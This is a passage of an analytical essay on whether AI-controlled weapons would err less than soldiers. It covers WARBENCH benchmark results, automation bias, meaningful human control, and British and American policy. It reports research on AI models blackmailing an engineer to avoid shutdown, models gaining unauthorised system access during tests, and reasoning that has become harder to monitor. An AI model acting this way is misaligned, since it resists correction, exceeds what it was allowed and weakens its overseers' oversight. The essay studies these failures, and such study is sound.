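Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0 per cent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0. Three large models with downloadable weights scored between 75.6 and 82.2, and three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of all violations, attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19 per cent. The large commercial models tended to err in close cases, such as balancing proportionality against several objectives at once. The small models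 often approved strikes on hospitals with no mention of their protected status.

Even the best model broke a rule about once in every twelve times that one applied. Omand could reasonably reply that no one had trained it for this work, and that 92 per cent compliance is an encouraging start. It is also unclear how exact the figure is. When Li and colleagues compared the three AI judges with human experts on 27 cases, the judges agreed with the experts between 85 and 93 per cent of the time. Having the judges vote probably removes some of their mistakes. But their error rate is about as large as the best model's violation rate, and three of the models tested also served as judges. The gap between large and small models is much too wide for these problems to explain, but the order of the top three is less certain.

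Li and colleagues found that models which mentioned more of the relevant legal constraints also respected more of them, and concluded that most violations come from failing to notice a rule. This is plausible, and it would be good news because developers can train models to notice rules. But the evidence is a correlation across nine models, and a stronger model would probably be better at both noticing and obeying rules even if noticing them did not help it obey.

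How often a model refused was a poor guide to how lawfully it would act. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1 per cent, although Claude's plans were more lawful. All the commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the fighting was just as violent. These refusals seem to reflect which subjects a company considers sensitive, so it would be strange to rely on them in a weapon.

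### Speed, stress and missing information

The speed results in WARBENCH are awkward for Omand. A drone out of radio contact has to carry its own computer, so Li and colleagues ran the three small models on a gaming laptop as a stand-in. The models took 27 to 31 seconds per decision on average, and almost none of their decisions met the five-second limit that Li and colleagues set for combat.

Engineers can speed up a model by compressing it, which means storing its internal numbers less precisely. The most compressed versions still took 17 to 20 seconds, and their legal compliance fell sharply, from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and by more than 20 points for each of the other two models. Their tactical skill declined by a smaller proportion. A weapons review should examine the compressed version, because an army that tested a full-sized model and then compressed it for use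 in a drone would be deploying a version it had not tested.

This has little bearing on simpler software. A program that recognises radar installations does not write a plan in English and can answer in a fraction of a second, but it cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain. The systems that might handle Omand's seven questions are currently the slow ones, and his warship example has the tightest time limits of all.

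A machine feels no fear under stress, but it can still perform worse in hard situations. Li and colleagues scored each plan's tactical quality from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.95 when the two sides were of similar size and 0.76 when one outnumbered the other by more than three to one. It scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities, which fits Omand's view that a crowded city is a more difficult setting. In the most lopsided battles, models sometimes proposed withdrawing too early or attacking against hopeless odds. A frightened officer might make the same mistakes for a different reason, and the civilians nearby would be no better off with the machine.

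Li and colleagues also imitated the confusion of war by deleting sentences from the scenarios or replacing them with contradictory reports. Claude's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40 per cent of the sentences missing, and to 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Contradictions had a larger effect, and replacing 40 per cent of the facts with conflicting ones lowered the score to 0.48.

Part of this decline was inevitable, because no commander can choose the right target when the sentence about it is missing. The way the models failed is more worrying, because they did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification. When facts about terrain and nearby civilians were missing, they often just compared troop numbers, and when reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other.

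These scores measured tactics rather than legality. Li and colleagues do not report whether the models proposed more unlawful attacks when they had less information. They probably did, since models that resolve conflicting reports by ignoring one of them would seldom take account of the doubt that ought to stop an attack.

### Training and instructing models on the law

The most direct test of Omand's prediction would be to train a model on IHL and observe how it behaves in situations not covered in its training. No such test seems to be public, though a model of roughly this kind exists. Drinkall lists Defense LLaMA, a version of Meta's model that the American company Scale AI tuned for military planning. Scale AI has said that the training material included humanitarian law, but outsiders cannot check whether the training changed the model's choice of targets.

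Five of the models in WARBENCH could reason at length before answering, which raised their legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Claude went from 92.0 to 94.5 per cent, and the small Qwen3.5-4B from 38.5 to 42.4. Li and colleagues found that models reasoning this way were more likely to check in writing whether a target had protection. They suggest that armed forces could tell a model to list three relevant legal constraints before it recommends anything. That sounds sensible and would take almost no effort, but they did not test it. Extended reasoning is also too slow for the drones Omand describes.

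In 2025, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado tested a standard safety instruction on eight models, using requests that openly violated humanitarian law. Most of the models refused even without it, and the instruction mainly improved their explanations. Some models still complied when requests used technical language or asked for computer code. An openly illegal order is a fairly easy case. The operators of the drone in Zaporizhzhia gave it a gas station as its destination, without explicitly asking it to commit a war crime.

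### When trained values carry over

Developers cannot train a weapon on every situation it may face. Omand's prediction therefore depends on whether good behaviour learned in some situations carries over to others. Researchers call this generalisation, and the most detailed evidence on it comes from work on AI assistants.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a known fault in Anthropic's older Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did something seriously wrong to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average.

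The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with a larger set of these examples. They then trained the model on conversations in which people asked for advice about their own dilemmas. This worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much material, although the model never faced the temptation itself in these conversations. The model trained this way also did better than the other versions on a wider set of tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

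Some of this is encouraging for Omand. It shows that values can carry over to situations quite unlike those in training, and that giving a model reasons helps more than giving it only examples of correct conduct. If the same holds for weapons, a developer should record a military lawyer's reasons for rejecting a strike as well as the decision.

The failures matter more for a ministry buying weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training leaves most of a fault in place and makes it harder to detect. If a contractor trained a drone on the ministry's own test scenarios, the drone would do very well on the test but might still be dangerous, so the testers would have to keep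 some scenarios secret.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original fault to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. The good behaviour did not fully carry over when the model could act through software tools. An exam like *ARMOR 2025* has a similar limitation, because it tests how a model answers questions rather than how it acts.

The problem has not gone away. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during security tests. Their usual safeguards were deliberately off, and a set-up mistake had given them internet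 access. The company blamed its own security, but also the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". A weapon on a mission also has a narrow task, and it will eventually face situations its designers did not expect.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models can receive identical final training and still end up with different values, depending on which written principles they had learned from earlier. An army adapting commercial models could therefore train two suppliers' models on the same thousand approved and rejected strikes and get weapons that make different decisions about the next one.

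### From assistants to weapons

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. They want people to name the system they mean instead of using the general term. Praise for one kind of system may not apply to another either, and Omand's essay moves rather freely from the arrival of generative AI to how drones perform.

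Results on assistants apply fairly directly to a weapon that uses a language model to judge its options, as Kitware's system does for battlefield medicine, but much less to a drone whose only AI is an image recogniser. An image recogniser does not process text, so developers cannot improve it by training it on stories about admirable machines. They would have only labelled pictures, which are examples without reasons, and examples of that kind helped least in the work on Claude.

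The goal is also different. Anthropic wants Claude never to blackmail anyone, so a model that errs on the side of refusing is usually safe. A weapon has to attack some people and spare others who may look much the same, and a warship's defences cannot hold fire every time there is doubt about an incoming object. Training a machine to kill lawfully may be harder than training it not to do harm, though no experiment has compared the two.

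Checking a model's motives by reading its reasoning is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its thinking, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is similarly harder to monitor. A log of stated reasons would be even less reliable in a weapon that used such a model.

### How often soldiers get it wrong

Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, supported his case for machines by pointing to people's poor record in war. He cited a US Army mental health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines serving in Iraq in 2006. In the survey, 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels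 of anger or signs of mental illness were more likely to have done so. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would.

The survey supports Omand's belief that stress and anger make people behave worse, but it does not show how often people attack the wrong target. It recorded attitudes and admitted misconduct, and some respondents may have kept quiet about worse acts. Most of the admitted misconduct was far less serious than an unlawful attack, and some of it, such as kicking people, has no equivalent for a drone.

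Investigations of real attacks are better evidence, though they do not give an error rate either. On 3 October 2015 the crew of an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. They were looking for a different building that they believed the Taliban had seized. According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft's targeting system had pointed them to an empty field, and they then chose the hospital because it roughly matched the description of their target. The hospital was on the US no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list.

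Kunduz is a very strong example for Omand's case. A program that compared the aircraft's aim with a list of protected places could have stopped the attack without any moral reasoning and without replacing the crew.

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 is a harder case for Omand's argument. American drone operators killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after tracking an aid worker's white Toyota for about eight hours in the belief that it carried a bomb. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, so the operators feared for other people's lives. But no one was shooting at the operators, and they had hours to look. The Air Force's inspector general blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes.

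Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the American military, found that a leading cause was mistaking civilians for fighters. The Takhar strike, where analysts merged two men's identities, was one such mistake. Omand contrasts AI with a human deciding "in three seconds under fire". But in both Takhar and Kabul, people at a safe distance spent hours or longer forming a false belief, and it isn't obvious that a machine would have recognized that it was false. The models in *WARBENCH* had a similar weakness. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and disregard the rest.

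None of these investigations counts the attacks that a crew considered and rightly called off. Without that number, nobody can say whether people attack wrongfully in one decision out of twenty or one out of two thousand, so there is no human error rate to compare with Omand's "fewer errors".

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give people and machines the same task. A long-range drone would usually replace an operator at a screen or a crew some distance away, so it shouldn't be compared with a frightened infantryman. On a warship facing a swarm, the machine should be compared with a tired crew that has seconds to act, and its advantage is likely to be greatest there.

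Both sides would also need the same information. If the machine gets a clean written summary and the person gets a shaky video, the test mostly measures who prepared the material. The reverse is a problem too. A soldier on the spot may know that the local wedding parties fire rifles into the air, and no sensor feed will contain that. The people in the test should have good software to help them as well, such as an alarm for protected sites, since an army that can afford an autonomous weapon can afford the alarm. (Such help has its own cost if people come to rely on it too much.)

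Testers would have to count errors in the same way for soldiers and machines, and include missed threats as well as wrongful attacks, because a drone that never fired would never attack a civilian. Suppose 10 attackers and 90 civilians approach a base. Soldiers stop 9 of the attackers and shoot 3 civilians, while a machine stops 5 attackers and shoots 1 civilian. The machine has made fewer wrongful attacks, but four more attackers have reached the base. To see which is better at telling attackers from civilians, testers would have to adjust the machine until it also stopped 9 attackers, then count how many civilians it shot.

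Errors and violations of the law need to be counted separately. A crew that attacks the wrong house after every feasible check has made a terrible mistake but may have broken no law. If a crew fires without looking and happens to hit a fighter, it has still broken the duty to verify its target. Omand writes of errors in general, and his claim could be true of mistakes but false of violations, or the reverse.

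In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his evidence to the House of Lords committee, Enemark points out that people sometimes spare an enemy whom the rules allow them to kill. Measures of rule-following and error would not capture this restraint. He also argues that advocates of autonomous weapons compare them with human frailty when they could have compared them with the potential for human improvement. If soldiers behaved worse in future, the machines could behave worse too and still pass. This is a good objection to using the human record as the only test, but a less persuasive reason to ignore that record, because a civilian in the next war will face soldiers as they are. Enemark adds that even if machines killed wrongfully less often per attack, they could still cause more wrongful deaths if they made armed conflict more frequent.

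The comparison must also allow for faults that a whole fleet shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human crews make a wrongful attack in 5 per cent of strikes, or about 50 in 1,000, mostly for unrelated reasons. Drone software normally errs in 1 per cent of strikes, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it has a hidden fault, such as mistaking water tankers for rocket launchers, which raises the rate to 20 per cent. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per cent, or 29 wrongful attacks per 1,000 strikes. That is fewer than the human crews make, but there is still a one-in-ten chance that the true number is about 200 rather than about 10. A trial held where there were no water tankers would not reveal the fault, because the software would err in 1 per cent of strikes with or without it.

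People also share faults, as the outdated American data on the school in Minab showed, so the difference between people and AI models is one of degree. Engineers can also correct every copy of shared software at once, which is not possible with human habits. In February 1991, American Patriot missile batteries had a timing error that grew the longer they ran. One battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours when its radar searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud. The battery never fired, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Corrected software arrived the next day.

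Whether the machine still errs less than people may therefore depend on how soon someone notices the fault. If the force in the example found and fixed it after 200 strikes, the faulty fleet would make about 40 wrongful attacks before the repair and 8 after it. That total of about 48 is slightly lower than the human crews' total. If the force found the fault only after 1,000 strikes, the total would be 200. A force would probably find the fault later if its drones destroyed their own logs.

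## Human supervision when no one approves each strike

In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, David Omand says he thinks combat now moves too fast for people to approve each attack. He would replace that approval with looser supervision, which he calls "meaningful human authority". One of people's main jobs would be to notice when a weapon has gone wrong.

### How short is the time?

Omand argues that when a weapon can strike within seconds of appearing on radar, a force that waits for human approval will respond too late, so it must let a machine decide. The argument also assumes, though Omand does not spell this out, that waiting for a person would do more harm than the machine's probable mistakes and that no one could have made the decision earlier.

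Omand gives the example of a warship in the Strait of Hormuz. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect an object flying 5 metres above it from about 28 kilometres away. Beyond that, the curve of the Earth hides the object. The time left to respond depends on the object's speed. If an officer has to approve every shot separately, it also depends on how many objects arrive together.

| Threat | Speed (metres per second) | Time to cover 28 km | Time per target if 30 arrive together |
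|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile | 900 | 31 seconds | 1 second |
| Slower anti-ship missile | 300 | 93 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Propeller drone | 50 | 9 minutes 20 seconds | 19 seconds |

Omand is right about the supersonic missile, since the ship's own interceptor also needs some of those 31 seconds to fly out. Propeller drones leave several minutes. His "only seconds" for a drone swarm comes mainly from the number of targets, and an officer can get round that by making one decision about the whole raid. She judges that thirty objects on converging courses are an attack, and the machine then works out which to shoot first. She has not approved each shot, but she has judged what is happening that day, which is more than setting limits in advance. (The table is generous to her. Small drones are hard to see on radar, and an enemy could launch them from a boat five kilometres away, which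 would leave 100 seconds.)

Missile defence on land can be faster still. People in Sderot, an Israeli town beside Gaza, have about 15 seconds between the siren and the impact of a rocket. Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground. No person could do that calculation in time, and there is little moral reason to want one to, because a rocket has no one on board. The danger is that a battery mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Commanders can reduce that danger hours in advance by closing some airspace or agreeing on routes for friendly aircraft.

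A jammed attack drone loses contact with its operator, but it isn't necessarily short of time. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), people picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could correct their flight path after losing the signal. Jamming such a drone interrupts its flight after a person has already chosen the target. Other drones can search for their own targets when the link fails, and Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that this is increasingly common in Ukraine.

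Jamming can mislead a drone as well as cut off its operator. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, and Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports one theory from the Latvian military that the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly because of jamming. If jamming was the cause, the drones lost human supervision when they were most likely to be wrong about their location.

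The attacker decides before launch what a drone will do if it loses contact. It can crash somewhere harmless, continue to the target its operator chose, or search for a target itself. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect. Some drones have no operator even without jamming. Those that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so they had been built to fly without an operator.

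In a planned strike on a building, the attacker nearly always sets the pace. NATO's targeting cycle has six phases, according to POST, the research office that advises the British Parliament on science and technology, and planners can repeat one if a photograph looks old. They have less time if an enemy commander visits the building for ten minutes, but letting him leave means losing an opportunity, which is less serious than losing a ship. A rocket launcher about to fire on a town is a harder case, because people could die if the attacker delays.

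Armies also cite speed when their problem is the number of strikes. POST reports that Ukraine's DELTA system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. At that rate, one officer approving every strike would have 43 seconds for each, while a hundred officers working eight-hour shifts would have 24 minutes for each. The shortage of trained officers is a real constraint, but a government can ease it by training more. Researchers at the defence think tank RUSI, quoted by UK Defence Journal, warn that aiming for a set number of targets in a set time can make a force more lethal while displacing human judgement.

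### What would count as control?

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It has been popular ever since, partly because people can agree on the phrase while disagreeing about what it means. Tsvetelina van Benthem made this point to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, citing a joint statement in which 70 states called for appropriate human judgement and control but accepted that they would differ about what was appropriate.

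The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a strict account of supervision with five levels. At the first, a person studies a target before starting any attack. At the second, software suggests targets for a person to choose from, and at the third it picks one and waits for approval. At the fourth, the software picks a target and gives a person a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth it attacks with no one involved. Sharkey rejected both the fourth and fifth levels, the fourth because people under time pressure tend to accept whatever the computer proposes. Omand's supervisor would operate at the fourth level when the link was working and there was time to step in, and at the fifth when the link failed.

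Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set a looser standard in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They asked that people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge that the attack is lawful, and that the weapon be properly tested and the people trained to use it. By this standard, a crew that fires a homing torpedo can be in control even though nobody steers it.

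*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the most developed philosophical account of such control and sets two conditions for it. **Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. **Tracing** requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain from design to use who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

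Neither condition requires anyone to approve each strike. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack a radar, and a school bus then parks beside it. She would have called off the attack had she known. If the drone detects the bus and turns away for that reason, it has tracked her reasons, even if she is asleep. A drone that cannot detect the bus fails the tracking condition, even if she is watching the screen but has no time to act. On this view, a drone that responds to such changes can give people more control than a requirement to approve each strike.

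This account suits Omand best, but its conditions would be hard to meet in practice. Tracking comes in degrees, and the two philosophers do not say how much is enough for a weapon. An army would have to find out how often its drone turned away when its commanders would have wanted it to. Tracing requires a person who understands the system, which is difficult if the system's judgements come from a large trained network.

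Omand writes of authority instead of control, and a person can have one without the other. A head teacher has authority over a school trip on the other side of the country, while the teacher on the coach controls it. Authority is a right to give orders, so a commander keeps it over a drone that can no longer receive them. Omand also wants supervisors to watch and intervene, which is a kind of control, but in his hardest cases they cannot do so.

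Humans can then exercise control only in advance, and how much they have depends heavily on how narrow the order is. Suppose a commander sends ten drones to a stretch of empty desert for one hour, with orders to attack only radars that are transmitting. She has a fairly good idea of what they will hit. If she sends them to a populated province for a week to attack any armed vehicle, she has very little idea, even if her authority and the moral weights she sets are the same. For a weapon that nobody can call back, limits on place, duration and type of target probably give humans more control than the weights do.

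### What a supervisor needs

Supervision can work well on a warship. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes Aegis, the air-defence system on many American warships. The crew write rules beforehand about which objects the ship may engage, and in its most automatic mode the system fires at anything that fits those rules. The crew keep watching, and one of them can turn a key to stop further launches. They train together on the system and know what its modes do. They are also on board, so an enemy cannot jam the link between them and their weapon.

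Few of these advantages carry over to a swarm of attack drones. To begin with, the supervisor needs time for each target. The number of supervisors required is roughly:

Supervisors = drones × minutes to check a target ÷ minutes between targets

If each of 20 drones picks a target every 10 minutes, the swarm picks two targets a minute. If a proper check takes 2 minutes, the swarm needs four people checking targets full time. One person would have 30 seconds for each target, and probably less in practice because the targets would not come at even intervals. The American company Anduril has advertised teams of autonomous systems under "a single human operator". According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack by its Altius drones. One person could do that carefully only for a small team or one that picks targets slowly.

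Supervisors also need to understand what the machine is about to do and why. They could not tell from a video feed and a label reading "rocket launcher, 94 per cent" whether the software had detected the people behind the launcher. A map of the area, the reason for the classification and a warning about nearby protected sites would help, but supervisors would need time to read them.

The power to stop a weapon gives a supervisor less control than it suggests if they lack the time or information to use it well. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary on the Lords committee, complained that he kept hearing that weapons would always be under human control "because you can switch it off". He said that was not what the committee was talking about.

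Stopping a weapon is also much more dangerous in some situations than in others. If a supervisor stops an attack drone by mistake, a target survives for now, but a supervisor who turns off a ship's defences during a raid may kill everyone on board, and will rightly hesitate to do it. The off switch is therefore most useful for attack drones, but those are the weapons most likely to lose their link to the supervisor.

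### Trusting the machine too much

Even a supervisor with a working link and enough time may accept what the machine proposes without questioning it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The best-known military examples come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

In March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. Much of the battery's communications equipment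 had not arrived, which made it harder to get help from headquarters.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Scharre, the operators were responding to a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers readied without meaning to fire. The system fired because it was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It reported that the batteries had operated largely automatically, a method suited to heavy missile attacks. But the Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Shooting down two friendly aircraft while engaging nine enemy missiles is a terrible record, even though an error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties might look excellent in a test report. With so many friendly aircraft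 and so few missiles, the crews should have been more doubtful of alarms. The panel recommended giving them more involvement and control.

These cases raise problems for both sides of the argument. A person in the crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, so requiring human approval would not have saved the two airmen. Under Omand's alternative, the same kind of crew would have been supervising a machine and had even less to do. A better remedy for the Tornado might have been a rule to wait a few seconds longer when a track was alone and friendly aircraft were using the area.

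Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied over-reliance in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answer. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge. The difficulty of the task and whether participants heard that the adviser was highly competent also affected the answers.

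That pattern suggests a short introductory course on AI might make a new supervisor worse at the job. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with nobody's life at stake. A trained crew might do better, or, as with the Patriot crew, its training might have taught it to trust the system. The experiment is good evidence that the tendency exists in many countries, but weaker evidence of how strong it would be in an operations room.

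Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg report, based on interviews with officials, that some staff at US Central Command relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System, the targeting software they used in the war with Iran. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says that an algorithm reportedly picked out the school in Minab and human reviewers missed the error. The claim that staff relied too much on the AI is based on officials' impressions rather than measurements, and a reviewer with the same outdated data might have missed the error without any AI.

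Since the strike, Palantir, the company behind Maven, has added software that re-examines the intelligence for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. This seems a sensible use of AI, because it gives a tired reviewer specific objections to consider. It would do harm if reviewers began to treat the absence of a warning as approval.

### British policy on human involvement

In 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that the country's weapons would always be under human control. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires only "context-appropriate human involvement". Involvement is weaker than control, since a programmer who worked on a weapon five years ago counts as involved in it.

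The government told the United Nations in 2024 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. According to the Financial Times, it defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. A drone that chose and attacked its own targets would therefore not count as fully autonomous if officials considered the earlier human involvement appropriate and someone remained accountable. POST describes Britain as having a "meaningful human control" policy, which suggests a stricter commitment than the government's own wording does.

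The ministry has a good reason for its wording, because the right amount of human involvement depends on the context. It differs between a supersonic missile and a building, and a rule requiring approval of every shot could get a ship sunk. But the wording sets no minimum for any context. A government could keep the flexibility and still publish, for example, a rule that a person must approve every strike on land against a target that is not itself attacking.

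The Lords committee's final report, *Proceed with Caution* (December 2023), asked for more precision. It called human control over the deployment of autonomous weapons essential, both for moral agency and for obeying the law, and asked the government to adopt a definition of these weapons. Enemark had urged the committee to recommend one closer to those of the United States and the Red Cross. According to Computer Weekly, the government replied in February 2024 that caution was already embedded throughout its approach. It declined to adopt an official definition and argued that existing law already prohibited the conduct that worried the committee.

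Later that year the ministry issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, its internal rulebook for all AI, from logistics software to weapons. It turns five principles from the 2022 policy into duties: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers in the main defence organisations are responsible for ensuring that they do. These duties are a substantive response to the charge that the ministry has only a slogan. But JSP 936 leaves the degree of human involvement to be decided case by case, so the public still cannot tell how much the ministry would accept for a particular weapon.

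The decision is becoming more urgent because Britain is buying a great deal of this equipment. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) lists £5 billion for drones, more than £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web in the government's four-year investment plan. The web will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons.

The designers of the Digital Targeting Web want both more automation and continued human decisions. The Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), written for potential suppliers, tells them to "assume automation" and design for machine speed. It also requires people to stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, that wording leaves the decisions to the software, but the accompanying example has human operators checking the AI's output,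 so the ministry probably meant that the software should support human decisions. The same document asks suppliers how to produce quick and trustworthy records of decisions, which suggests that the ministry does not yet have the logs that Omand's proposal depends on.

One of POST's hypothetical examples of the web resembles Omand's warship. Several enemy drones approach a British base on an island, and a navy ship shoots down some of them. People at a nearby headquarters then confirm the threat and order a jet to deal with the rest. In this example, there is time for a person to decide during the attack.

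Ministers have been less definite. In late May 2026, a week before Omand's talk, the armed forces minister Al Carns told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain also needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop" when required. He thought enemies would not care whether they had a human in the loop. Carns insisted that his view was consistent with existing policy, and he was probably right, which shows how much that policy allows. The government had already begun reviewing the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February. Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and in August he signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data.

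Critics disagree about how much needs to change. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that distinction and precautions require human judgement, which leaves little room for Omand's approach. Cole and Wilkinson accept that Britain will expand military AI but want mandatory testing and more openness about how forces use it. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that removing people from targeting decisions could greatly strain the law on responsibility and civilian protection. International lawyers also told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly forbids this.

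### The American directive

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often think it does. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, says that the people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any force it uses. As Just Security explains, an operator need not be in constant control, and the phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the lack of a definition was deliberate because the right level of judgement varies with the circumstances. British policy is about as vague on this point.

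The directive is much clearer about which weapons it covers and who must examine them. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the machine can do once activated, so officials cannot avoid the label by pointing to human involvement at an earlier stage. Senior officials have to review such weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies. According to a Gallego (2026) letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the procedures are also meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area and allow someone to end an attack. (Ruben Gallego is a Democratic senator from Arizona.)

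One exemption from the full review closely fits the speed argument. It covers supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, provided the targets are equipment, not people. Omand's warship could qualify, but a drone searching a town for vehicles would need the full review. Omand could adopt this distinction without giving up much of his case, since nearly all his examples of extreme time pressure are defensive.

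The directive is less clear when a person approves a group of targets. Just Security gives the example of an officer who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive twenty minutes later. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation. The same problem could arise for the naval officer who approves fire against a whole raid, if an airliner or a fishing boat later enters the area. Her approval should cover only objects that the ship has tracked since she gave it, and the crew should ask for approval again for new ones when they have time.

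On 5 June 2026, two days after Omand's talk, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the order's aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego objected that a hurried revision could reduce testing and limit human judgement, putting American troops, allies and civilians at risk. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the one to compare with British policy.

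The Pentagon is preparing a new command to use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had received deadlines for it, two months after Hegseth proposed it. The speed of combat would justify a faster review of software that protects ships from missiles, especially if the enemy had just changed its tactics, but not shorter testing of a drone that will search a town for targets, because the army that sends it can wait.

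## Who is responsible, and whether a machine may decide to kill

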